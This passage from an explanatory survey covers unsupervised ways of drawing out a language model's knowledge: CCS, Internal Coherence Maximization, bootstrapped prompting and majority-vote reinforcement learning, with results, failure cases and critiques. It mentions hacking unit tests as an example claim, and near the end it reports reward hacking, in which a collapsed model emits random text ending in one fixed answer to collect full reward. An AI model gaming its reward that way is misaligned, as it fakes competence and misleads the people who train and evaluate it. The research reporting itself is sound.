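| Random words | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |

CCS improves a lot but still clearly trails the supervised probe. Laurito and colleagues also found Alice less distracting than Farquhar and colleagues had. In their experiment on Mistral-7B, most CCS probes did little better than chance on the reviews, but only a few followed Alice.

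Clustering did not make CCS less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When the prompt said that a careful Professor Smith was answering, CCS accuracy on a set of tricky factual claims rose from 66% to 76% without clustering and from 65% to 76% with it. The supervised probe scored 81% with either prompt, so the right answers were equally available in the activations both times, and the wording changed only how easily an unsupervised method could find them. A user without gold labels would not know which prompt to trust. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) also tried the clustering method in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* and still concluded that prominent features mislead unsupervised methods.

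### A later comparison

The January 2026 version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tests CCS on newer models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It also tests Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which fine-tunes a model on labels the model has generated itself. On GSM8K, where the task was to judge solutions to school mathematics problems, CCS scored 67% and ICM scored 77%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, CCS scored 63% and ICM scored 91%. On Alpaca, where the task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses, CCS scored 53%, barely above chance, and ICM scored 68%.

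Wen and colleagues used gold labels to choose the best layer for CCS and the better of its two possible directions, so these scores, if anything, overstate its accuracy. However, the newer method fine-tuned the model while CCS trained only a linear probe, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the result on TruthfulQA is particularly disappointing because CCS was meant to find the truth where a model might otherwise repeat a human misconception. The 70-billion-parameter model contained enough knowledge to answer about nine in ten of these questions correctly, but CCS recovered much less of it.

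## Internal Coherence Maximization: choosing labels that predict one another

While CCS connects each claim only to its own negation, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) connects all the questions to one another. ICM, which did better in the comparison by Wen and colleagues, searches for a set of true/false labels in which a model can guess each label from the rest, then fine-tunes the model on those labels.

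ICM starts from a base model, a language model that has been pretrained on text but not yet trained as an assistant. Wen and colleagues argue that such a model has already learned concepts like truth and helpfulness, so later training only needs to draw them out, which they call elicitation.

### Scoring a set of labels

Suppose a prompt contains a hundred solutions to maths problems, each marked "True" or "False", followed by one more solution without a mark. If the marks follow a pattern that the model recognises, such as whether the solution is correct, it can predict the missing one with confidence. If they are random, it can't. Mutual predictability repeats this test for every label in the set:

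P(D) = Σᵢ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

Here D is the set of labelled examples, *x*ᵢ is one example and *y*ᵢ is its label. The highest possible value is 0, which requires the model to assign probability 1 to every label given the other labelled examples.

Labelling every example "True" would also make a very predictable pattern. To discourage this degenerate solution, the full score subtracts a penalty for contradictions:

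U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

I(D) counts the contradictions between labels. For maths solutions (GSM8K) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), two different answers to a question can't both be true. For pairs of chatbot responses (Alpaca), A can't be better than B if B is better than A. The weight α starts at 50, and Wen and colleagues sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 when the search rejects too many labels.

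Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

(Unit tests are automatic checks on a program. Hacking them means making the program pass without doing its job.)

Claims 1 and 2 need opposite labels, and so do claims 3 and 4, which leaves four of the sixteen possible sets of labels. The table uses invented probabilities to compare three of these with the set that labels all four claims true.

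| Labels of claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | α × P(D) | I(D) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 0.95 | −10.3 | 0 | −10.3 |
| true, false, true, false | 0.80 | −44.6 | 0 | −44.6 |
| false, true, true, false | 0.55 | −119.6 | 0 | −119.6 |
| true, true, true, true | 0.96 | −8.2 | 4 | −12.2 |

The last set contains two contradictions, and the formula counts each twice, once from each side. Without the penalty, this set would have the best score.

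The second set reverses every label in the first. CCS gives both sets the same loss, but ICM prefers the first here because the model has learned from ordinary text that honesty does less harm than lying, so it predicts labels that fit that pattern more confidently. The third set follows neither pattern, so its labels predict one another poorly.

### Searching for the best set

There are 2²⁵⁶⁰ ways to label the 2,560 training examples for GSM8K, so no program can try them all. ICM uses a search based on simulated annealing, a technique that sometimes accepts a worse solution early on to avoid getting stuck. It works as follows:

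1. Choose eight examples at random, give them random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose another example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples that a rule connects to labelled ones are up to 100 times as likely to come up.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable after reading the other labelled examples.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples involved and keep the pair with the highest score.
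5. Keep the new set if its score is higher. If the score has fallen by *d*, keep the new set with probability exp(−*d*/*T*), and otherwise go back to the old one.
6. Lower *T* and return to step 2.

The temperature *T* is 10/(1 + 0.99 log *n*) at step *n*. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at step 1 and a 2% chance at step 1,000.

The repair in step 4 comes before the comparison in step 5 because a correct new label may contradict a wrong one already in the set. If the search scored the set before resolving the contradiction, it might reject the new label. By repairing first, the search can change the older label instead.

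Wen and colleagues found that starting the search with eight random labels worked better than starting with none or many. With none, the model had too little context to understand the task and did little better than chance. Labelling every example at the start, at random or with the model's own first guesses, often trapped the search in a poor solution. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. On average, the search needed between two and four steps per label.

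### Results against gold and human labels

The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B for the other tasks. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned copies of each base model on labels from different sources, then tested the copies on new examples.

| Task | ICM labels | Gold labels | Crowdsourced human labels | Labels from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging maths solutions (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% |
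| Spotting misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% |
| Choosing the better response (Alpaca) | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% |

ICM came within about a point of gold labels on the first two tasks. On Alpaca it beat the human labels, but these were a weak baseline because they were noisier than the labels used for testing. Each training label came from one person, while each test label came from a majority of four.

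Another task was to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. Five hired annotators got 60% right. Llama 3.1 70B scored 79.7% with ICM labels and 80.5% with gold labels, so the model had used cues that the annotators missed. Wen and colleagues designed the method for cases like this, where human labels would have limited the model's accuracy.

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to ethics in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. They tested four models on 2,024 questions from Norm Bank, a collection of everyday moral judgments by crowd workers, and each model's ICM labels matched the workers' judgments at least 81% of the time. On ETHICS, a benchmark that covers several moral theories, ICM raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 65% to 86% on commonsense morality, but only from 52% to 60% on utilitarian questions, such as which of two experiences is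 more pleasant.

Both benchmarks record what people thought, and ETHICS excludes cases on which annotators disagreed. High scores therefore show that ICM recovers widely shared opinions, but not what it would do when such an opinion is wrong.

### An assistant without human labels

Wen and colleagues also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025. Many examples were too long to fit together in one prompt, so the team used a faster version of the algorithm. This version divides the examples into groups, fine-tunes a copy of the model on the labels of all but one group, and uses that copy to relabel the remaining group. When related labels conflict, the label with the highest model confidence determines the others.

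They labelled 5,000 pairs of responses this way and used them to train a reward model, which scores an assistant's responses during reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained another reward model on high-quality human labels of the kind Anthropic uses for its products. They then trained an assistant with each reward model and scored the results with a third, based on Claude 4 Opus.

The two assistants had about the same average score. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were especially good for maths and code, where it is clearer which answer is right.

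The first version of the paper, from June 2025, reported a more favourable result with a weaker model. According to the researchers' own summary, *Unsupervised Elicitation* (2025), an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku beat its human-supervised counterpart. Tests of the reward models in the revised paper show a similar pattern. With 5,000 examples, ICM slightly outperformed human labels for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but human labels were better for Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult parts of the test, most of the reward models scored close to chance, but the Claude 4 Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%, so it had evidently learned something from those labels that ICM couldn't elicit.

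ICM did much better when human labels were scarce. Using 5,000 unlabelled pairs, it beat training on 512 human labels by 15.2% on average for Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

### Coherent labels against equally accurate ones

To test whether ICM's labels work well only because these models tolerate some mistakes in their training data, Wen and colleagues compared them with other labels, to which they had added random errors until both sets were equally accurate. Examples with ICM's labels consistently led to substantially better answers, so the number of mistakes was not the only thing that mattered.

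Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, repeated the comparison with opinion surveys. They had Llama 3.1 70B label how people in a given country or political party would answer survey questions, then put the labelled questions into a prompt and tested the model on new questions. With ICM labels, the model was 71.7% accurate on an international survey and 81.9% on an American one, compared with 71.2% and 81.0% with the real survey answers. With labels that were as accurate as ICM's but less coherent, it scored about eight points lower on both surveys, and on the international one it did no better than with no examples.

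Mahbub and colleagues conclude that coherence matters more than the accuracy of individual labels, but which questions are mislabeled could also explain the result. ICM's mistakes probably fall on questions that are difficult or ambiguous for the model, while random changes also put wrong labels on easy questions. A prompt that marks an obviously false claim as true may harm the model's performance much more than one with a mistake on a hard question. If so, any method that labels the easy questions correctly would avoid part of the harm that random changes cause.

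The survey results also show that coherence has little to do with truth. The same procedure found useful, coherent labels for both Democrats and Republicans, who disagree about many of the questions. The group described in the prompt determines which set of labels the search finds. This is the alternative systems objection again, but this time real groups of people hold the competing systems.

ICM was less reliable for groups that the model had little information about. It did not significantly improve results for Nigeria or Russia, and results for Brazil got worse. Mahbub and colleagues then obtained the real answers to the four questions per country that the model was least certain about, and reran the search with these answers fixed. This raised accuracy for Nigeria by 33 points to 70%, whereas using four randomly chosen questions gave only 42%. A few real answers can therefore improve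 accuracy substantially when the model's initial predictions are poor.

Wen and colleagues found that removing the rules against contradictions made results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, the search without the rules almost always ended by giving every example the same label. They concluded that mutual predictability is responsible for most of the method's performance and that the rules mainly prevent this kind of collapse.

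### Where the right answers come from

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of how a model can become more accurate without labels. They argue that the supervision came from pretraining, which made some sets of answers much more probable than others, and that a search for coherence draws on what the model learned then.

They prove a guarantee for a learner that has *N* gold labels and also favours sets of answers that the model finds probable. Let *B* be the number of bits it takes to write down all the right answers in a code based on the model's predictions. The better the model predicts the right answers, the smaller *B* is. With 95% probability, the learner's accuracy is at least

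1 − √((4*B* + 11.5)/*N*)

With 10,000 gold labels, this guarantees about 80% accuracy if *B* is 100, but only 37% if *B* is 1,000. If a misconception is more natural to a model than the truth, *B* is larger and the guarantee is weaker. ICM uses no gold labels, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that pretraining data can play the same role as gold labels. They also point out that the method with the best worst-case guarantee may not be the best in practice.

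They reply to the objection that coherence could lead a model to a conspiracy theory. They argue that most false systems contradict the pretraining data and so start with a low probability. But a low starting probability may not be enough. Suppose two questions each have three possible answers, one from a conspiracy theory and two ordinary ones. The model expects anyone who gives one of the conspiracy answers to give the other. It assigns the theory a probability of 5% and spreads the remaining 95% evenly over the four combinations of ordinary answers, so each has about 24%.

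Qiu and colleagues measure coherence by the probability of the whole set of answers, which ranks the conspiracy theory last. But the conspiracy theory has perfect mutual predictability, because each of its answers implies the other. In an ordinary set, each answer makes the other only 50% likely. With five questions instead of two, there would be 32 ordinary sets with a probability of 3% each. The conspiracy theory would then score highest on both measures, even though the model still assigns a 95% probability to its being wrong.

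Real questions are more closely connected than the ordinary answers in this example, and true answers often support one another too. But the example shows that searching for the most coherent set of answers can select a rigid system over a looser one that is more likely to contain the truth.

Wen and colleagues built one task that ICM was certain to fail. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned it. The prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM performed no better than random guessing.

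The right labels in this task are perfectly coherent, since a reader who saw enough of them could easily work out the rest. But labels based on a preference for poems about the moon would be just as coherent, and nothing in pretraining links either preference to good poetry. Wen and colleagues conclude that the method can only elicit concepts that are already salient to the model when it reads the task.

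### What simpler methods achieve

ICM has several parts, and some may contribute little. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested them separately in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026). They compared the model's score without examples to its score with many gold-labelled examples in its prompt, and measured how much of that gap each method closed. If the model scored 50% without examples and 70% with them, a method that scored 65% would close 75% of the gap.

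The simplest method put a few examples with random labels into the prompt. Random labels don't indicate which answers are right, but the examples still show the model the task and the answer format. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought accuracy to within a point of that achieved with gold labels. On GSM8K, accuracy reached about 61% with random labels, but kept rising to about 68% with gold labels.

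The researchers then tried bootstrapping, in which the model's answers from one round become the examples for the next. The model first labelled some examples without help. Each second-round prompt included eight of these, and the final prompts included 128 of the second round's answers. They also combined bootstrapping with the rules against contradictions. For instance, when two maths solutions gave different answers, only the one the model was more confident in could be labelled true.

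| Method | Gap closed by prompting | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency rules | 83–100% | 91–99% |

The ranges cover the datasets. The fine-tuned models trained repeatedly on the labels each method produced. Even fine-tuning on the model's first guesses, after correcting contradictions, did almost as well as fine-tuning on gold labels on Alpaca and GSM8K.

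None of these methods searches directly for mutually predictable labels. Bootstrapping may still increase mutual predictability, because the model chooses each new label after reading earlier ones, so the results don't prove that mutual predictability is irrelevant. But they show that ICM's compute-intensive search is mostly unnecessary on these tasks. In a note later added to the forum post announcing the paper by Wen and colleagues, the writer said that follow-up work had left them "more skeptical that mutual predictability is load-bearing".

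ICM is much slower than bootstrapping. To check one new label, it has to recalculate the probability of every label already in the set, so doubling the number of examples roughly quadruples the work. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 examples with Llama 3.1 70B on four powerful chips, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

They also noticed that the original prompts ended with an unnecessary space. Llama models usually treat a space as the beginning of the next word, so when "The capital of France is" was followed by a space, the model continued with a number instead of "Paris". Removing the space improved accuracy a little when the prompt had no examples, and more when it had examples with random labels. Some of ICM's original advantage over plain prompting may therefore have come from a badly formatted prompt.

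### More data, leaked labels and failed reproductions

Wen and colleagues trained on 2,000 to 2,600 examples per task. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many, so Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with about 30,000 examples. Training on gold labels gave accuracy about ten points higher than it had with the smaller sets. The unsupervised methods improved less or, in most cases, not at all, and some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy within one or two passes through the data.

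Generating the labels once and leaving them fixed prevented the collapse, but the larger dataset still gave bootstrapping no advantage. The researchers suggest that long training on gold labels teaches a model new things, while the unsupervised methods only draw out knowledge it already has. They didn't run ICM on this much data, but the results are consistent with ICM's weaker performance against 5,000 human labels for Claude 4 Sonnet.

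Wen and colleagues describe the rule for TruthfulQA as "two different answers cannot both be true", but Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the experiments used the gold labels to decide which answers belonged together. Two answers had to receive the same label if their gold labels matched and different labels if they didn't.

This rule provides a lot of information about the correct labels. Six answers to one question can be labelled in 64 ways, but the rule allows only two. If one answer is easy enough for the model to label correctly, the rule determines the correct labels for the other five.

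One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its country's government. The proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. All four have the same gold label, so the rule allows the search to label them all true or all false. They can't all be the biggest, so even a model that knows nothing about these cities could correctly choose all false.

The leak makes the 90.9% on TruthfulQA hard to interpret. It probably doesn't account for the whole improvement, because removing the rules made the results only moderately worse. Wen and colleagues had worried that their results were too close to those with gold labels, so they reran the method on a copy of the data without the labels, but this check would not detect information that entered through the rules.

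Shrivastava and colleagues then tried to reproduce ICM with the original code, after confirming the settings with its creators. On Alpaca, label accuracy reached about 75% and then fell to about 46%, worse than guessing, before the search had labelled all 256 examples. On the blog posts, accuracy rose to about 65% and then drifted down to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. Mahbub and colleagues and Alizadeh and colleagues both used ICM successfully, which suggests that the method can work, but it may be sensitive to details.

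Stopping the search at its best point would avoid the collapse, but someone without gold labels can't tell when that point comes. Qiu and colleagues had the same problem when they applied a related algorithm to sets of 100 school maths questions, using a model with only 1 billion parameters. Over 40 rounds, average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9%, though this is partly because the highest of 40 noisy scores is bound to include some luck. The best round came at number 20 on average, but the published margin of error implies that it typically varied by about 16 rounds from run to run, so no fixed stopping point would have worked well for every run.

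### When something else is more salient than truth

The benchmarks so far all favoured unsupervised methods, because they contained similar numbers of true and false examples, every example had a right answer, and no other feature was more salient to the model than correctness. Canavan and colleagues built datasets that broke each of these conditions. They tested bootstrapped prompting, as a substitute for ICM that takes less compute, along with CCS, PCA and several other methods that use probes.

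For the first test, they gave Llama 3.1 8B two solutions to a maths problem, one right and one wrong, and added a feature to one of them at random. The most damaging feature was a statement in the prompt that a professor agreed with that answer, which lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to a solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and rewriting it in the past or future tense by less than 2. The professor's opinion probably had a larger effect because models attend more to it.

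A more realistic test used statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website. Each statement had one label for whether it was accurate and another for whether it was left-wing, and the two were unrelated. Every method mostly sorted the statements by politics when the prompt asked about politics, but nearly every method, including bootstrapped prompting, still did so when the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct.

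This failure differs from the one with the poems about the sun, where the model had no way to determine the right answer. In this case the prompt stated the question clearly, but political leaning was a more prominent pattern. Checking only whether the labels fit together would not have revealed the problem.

Bootstrapped prompting did better on a collection of online comments. The prompt asked whether each comment was sexually explicit. Most methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness, but the labels from bootstrapped prompting matched explicitness better. Unlike a probe, bootstrapped prompting uses the model's predictions of the words "True" and "False" after the question. This may help keep the labels tied to the question, but the PolitiFact results show that it isn't always enough.

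### Unbalanced data and unanswerable questions

In practice, nobody knows how many of the unlabelled examples are correct. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct maths solutions in the training set from none to all. When every solution was correct, CCS and PCA did significantly worse than with a balanced set. This is expected from the earlier account of normalisation, because subtracting the averages removes any difference that is the same for every pair.

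When trained only on incorrect solutions, CCS and PCA did at least as well as with a balanced set, although by the same reasoning they should also have failed. Canavan and colleagues don't have an explanation. An unbalanced dataset is therefore a risk, but its effect is hard to predict from the theory.

Their last test mixed maths solutions with political opinions, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. Such opinions have no agreed right answer, so a good method should give them scores near the middle and save its extreme scores for the maths. The researchers measured this with a quantity they call relative confidence:

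relative confidence = ½ Var(maths scores) / Var(all scores)

Var is the variance, which measures how spread out the scores are. Each kind of question makes up half of the total. If the maths scores have a variance of 4 and the political scores a variance of 1, with the same average, relative confidence is 80%. If the two kinds of question have identical scores overall, it is 50%. A perfect result would be close to 100%.

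Every method without gold labels for the mixed data stayed below 60%. Given one correct and one incorrect maths solution, some of them ranked the correct one higher more than 80% of the time. But some of those methods, including bootstrapped prompting, were just as confident about politics. CCS failed differently. It gave the maths and the political statements different ranges of scores, so it had in effect learned to recognise which dataset an example came from.

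Confidence is therefore a poor guide to which of the resulting labels to trust. A user who kept only the most confident labels, as some self-training methods do, would keep many for questions that have no answer.

### Partial help from ensembles and easy tasks

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways of making the methods more robust. One was to combine many probes, hoping that at least some would track the truth. They added up 128 or 256 probes one at a time, using either random probes or the leading directions from PCA. If a new probe disagreed with the existing combination on most examples, they reversed its answers before adding it. This prevents the probes from cancelling each other out, but it also makes the combination follow the majority, so a distraction that affects most of the probes will still affect the result.

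The other approach was to train a probe on gold labels from an easy task, using statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then apply it to the harder questions. This avoids the problem of an unbalanced training set because the probe never trains on the hard examples, but it relies on the model representing truth similarly for both kinds of question. The researchers also tried mixed methods, such as training a probe on the CCS loss and the easy labels together, or giving more weight to the probes that did best on the easy task.

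Combinations of PCA probes were the only methods whose answers about the PolitiFact statements matched factual accuracy better than political leaning. But when the researchers weighted such a combination by its success on the easy task and applied it to the mixture of maths and politics, it was worse than other methods at telling right maths solutions from wrong ones. No technique did well on all three challenges, and choosing the right one for a dataset would require the gold labels that these methods are meant to replace.

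## Majority vote over a model's own answers as the training reward

Majority-vote training has a model answer the same question repeatedly, treats the most frequent answer as correct and rewards the model for giving it. Unlike Internal Coherence Maximization, which compares answers to different questions, it needs no rules connecting the questions and no search over labels. But it needs final answers that a program can compare, so most of the experiments use mathematics.

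### From fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Huang, Gu and colleagues used the vote to select fine-tuning data. They sampled 32 worked solutions per question from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and fine-tuned the model on every solution that reached the most common answer. In one of their examples, a family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 main courses and tips 20%. Two of three solutions gave $108 and went into the training data, while the third left out the appetizer, gave $96 and was excluded.

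On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the majority vote among PaLM's answers was right 74.4% of the time before this training and 82.1% after it. Across the datasets in the study, a single answer from the trained model was at least about as accurate as a majority vote among the original model's answers. Answers with a larger share of the votes were more often right. Wrong majorities tended to be narrow, so they contributed fewer solutions to the training data.

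All these labels came from the starting model. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, turned the vote into a reward that changes as the model does. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. One training step works like this:

1. Sample 64 solutions to each question in a batch.
2. Extract the final answers and find the most frequent one, which need not have more than half the votes.
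3. Keep 32 of the solutions. Give each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most frequent one and 0 otherwise.
4. Subtract the average reward for that question, so that matching solutions get positive scores and the others get negative ones.
5. Update the model to make solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

The next step draws new samples from the updated model, so the label for a question can change during training.

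*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how majority-vote rewards can go wrong. Of 32 solutions, 18 share one wrong answer, 10 give the right answer and 4 give other wrong answers. The average reward is 18/32, or about 0.56. Subtracting it from each solution's reward gives the 18 majority solutions a score of 0.44 each and the other 14 a score of −0.56 each. The update makes the shared wrong answer more likely, and it penalizes each of the 10 right solutions as much as each of the 4 other wrong ones.

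### How much accuracy improved

Despite this risk, Zuo and colleagues measured large gains. The table shows how often a single answer was right before and after training on each benchmark. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
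| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2% | 35.6 → 68.1% | 46.7 → 83.4% | 29.1 → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0% | 32.6 → 59.3% | 55.8 → 83.2% | 33.2 → 37.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7% | 57.8 → 69.1% | 82.3 → 89.3% | 48.1 → 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0% | 23.3 → 32.3% | 48.6 → 63.7% | 30.8 → 34.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0% | 15.4 → 24.8% | 40.8 → 51.0% | – |

Training also made voting more accurate. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the most frequent of 64 answers was right 66.4% of the time before training and 85.2% after. Training the same model on the correct answers to the same test questions gave only slightly better results. Training on one benchmark also improved accuracy on the others, so the model had not just memorised answers.

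The gains on GPQA were much smaller, perhaps partly because its questions are multiple choice. As with Lewis's witnesses, agreement is weaker evidence when there are few wrong answers to choose from.

### Would random rewards have worked too?

Qwen models also improve when trained with rewards unrelated to the right answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from gold labels. A gain under majority vote therefore doesn't prove that the votes contained useful information.

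Researchers have offered three explanations for this. The first is clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. This limit can favour outputs that were already likely, such as this model's reasoning in computer code.

The second explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The third explanation is that the gains depend on a strong starting model, since some models outside the Qwen family also improve and the bias from clipping seems too small to teach anything. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

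The prompt also matters. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that small changes in prompt format can greatly shift the starting accuracy of Qwen-Math models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training another model, OLMo-2, with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. Evidently, some useful behaviour was already available, and a suitable prompt was enough to bring it out.

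Some of the results from TTRL fit this picture. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest. A model that does almost as badly on easy problems as on hard ones is probably failing at something besides mathematics, such as finishing within the length limit or putting its answer in the expected form. After training on the easiest problems, its average solution to them fell from 2,339 tokens to 624, and its accuracy on them rose to 71.2%. Almost any training that made the model stop sooner might have produced part of this improvement.

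The objection is much weaker for other models. In the experiments that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, random rewards did little for Llama models or made them worse, whereas majority vote improved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 15 points on MATH-500 and 9 on AMC. These gains are smaller than those for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but they are better evidence that the votes themselves help. The random-reward and majority-vote experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B used different settings, so subtracting one gain from the other would not show how much the votes added.

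### When the most frequent answer is right

The classic argument for voting comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who analysed jury decisions in 1785. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to language models. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of *N* votes is independently right with probability *p*. If *N* is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

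P(majority right) = Σ C(*N*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *N*/2

Here C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* votes are right. As *N* grows, this probability approaches 1 if *p* is above one half and 0 if *p* is below it.

| Number of votes | Majority right, if *p* = 0.6 | Majority right, if *p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
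| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Samples from a language model meet Condorcet's independence condition better than most juries do, because the program draws each one separately. But they all share the model's tendencies, so they can repeat the same mistake. If the model leans towards a wrong answer, taking more samples makes the majority more likely to choose it.

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as it is more likely than any other answer. *Label-free steering* (2026) proves that if the right answer is ahead by some margin, the chance of a wrong label falls exponentially with the number of samples.

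A majority vote still needs many samples when the top two answers are close in probability. Suppose the most likely answer has a probability of 40%, the second most likely has 35%, and the remaining 25% is spread thinly over many others. The second answer gets more votes than the first about 30% of the time with 64 samples, and about 3% of the time with 1,000.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of error in the majority answer. One is bad luck in sampling, which more samples can fix. The other is that the model's most likely answer is wrong. More samples can't fix that, and it generally can't be detected without outside information, because a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one.

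### Rewarding the leader

Training on the vote then widens the gap between the leading answer and the runner-up. Suppose an update multiplies the leading answer's probability by *e*, about 2.72, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If the top two answers start at 40% and 35%, the leader rises to 0.4*e*/(0.4*e* + 0.6), or about 64%, and the runner-up falls to about 21%. The table shows the effect of further updates.

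| Updates | Leader | Runner-up | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 1 | 64% | 21% | 15% |
| 2 | 83% | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 93% | 4% | 3% |

These numbers are the same whichever answer is correct, so accuracy on this question rises from 40% to 93% if the most common answer is right and falls from 35% to 4% if the second most common answer is right.

The multiplying factor comes from a standard formula in reinforcement learning. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) consider training that maximises the expected reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the current model. The best solution multiplies the current probability of each response by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. A response that matches the vote has a reward of 1, so its probability grows by a factor of *e*^(1/β)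 relative to responses that don't match. Setting β to 1 gives the factor in the example, though a real update moves the model only part of the way to this solution.

He and colleagues prove that repeated updates of this kind drive the probability of the initial majority answer to 1, assuming that each update raises that probability and that the majority answer never changes. They call this sharpening, because the model's initial majority answer stays the same and only becomes more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had already stated a similar result.

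One experiment tested how sharpening works in practice by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time. The reward was the model's confidence in its own solution, which is closely related to majority vote. For 22 of the problems, training strengthened the answer the model already preferred, whether right or wrong. In the other three, it corrected two wrong answers and made one right answer wrong.

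Training on many questions at once can do better than this. If every question kept its initial majority answer, accuracy could not exceed that of the initial vote, which was 66.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. But after training, the model's single answers were more accurate than that, and its majority vote reached 85.2%, so the majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on at least 94 of the 500 questions. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, attribute this to the fact that all questions share the same model parameters, so training on one question changes the answers to others.

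### Accuracy rises, then falls

Shared parameters can also make a model worse. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority-vote rewards on DAPO, a collection of about 17,000 maths problems. Early in training, the model matched or exceeded a copy trained on gold labels. Later, its answers continued to agree more with each other, but its accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell. They varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number of samples and penalty for drift. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

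Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They trained the model separately on three sets of problems and tested it on others. Its peak accuracy was about double its accuracy before training with all three sets. With the two easier sets, it essentially matched the best results from training with gold labels. With the hardest set, DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the accuracy that training with gold labels eventually reached, and then fell sharply.

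The fall coincided with a sudden jump in agreement among the samples. Shafayat and colleagues found that, after the collapse, the model produced essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This earned the full reward, as with the model that answered 0 to every science problem.

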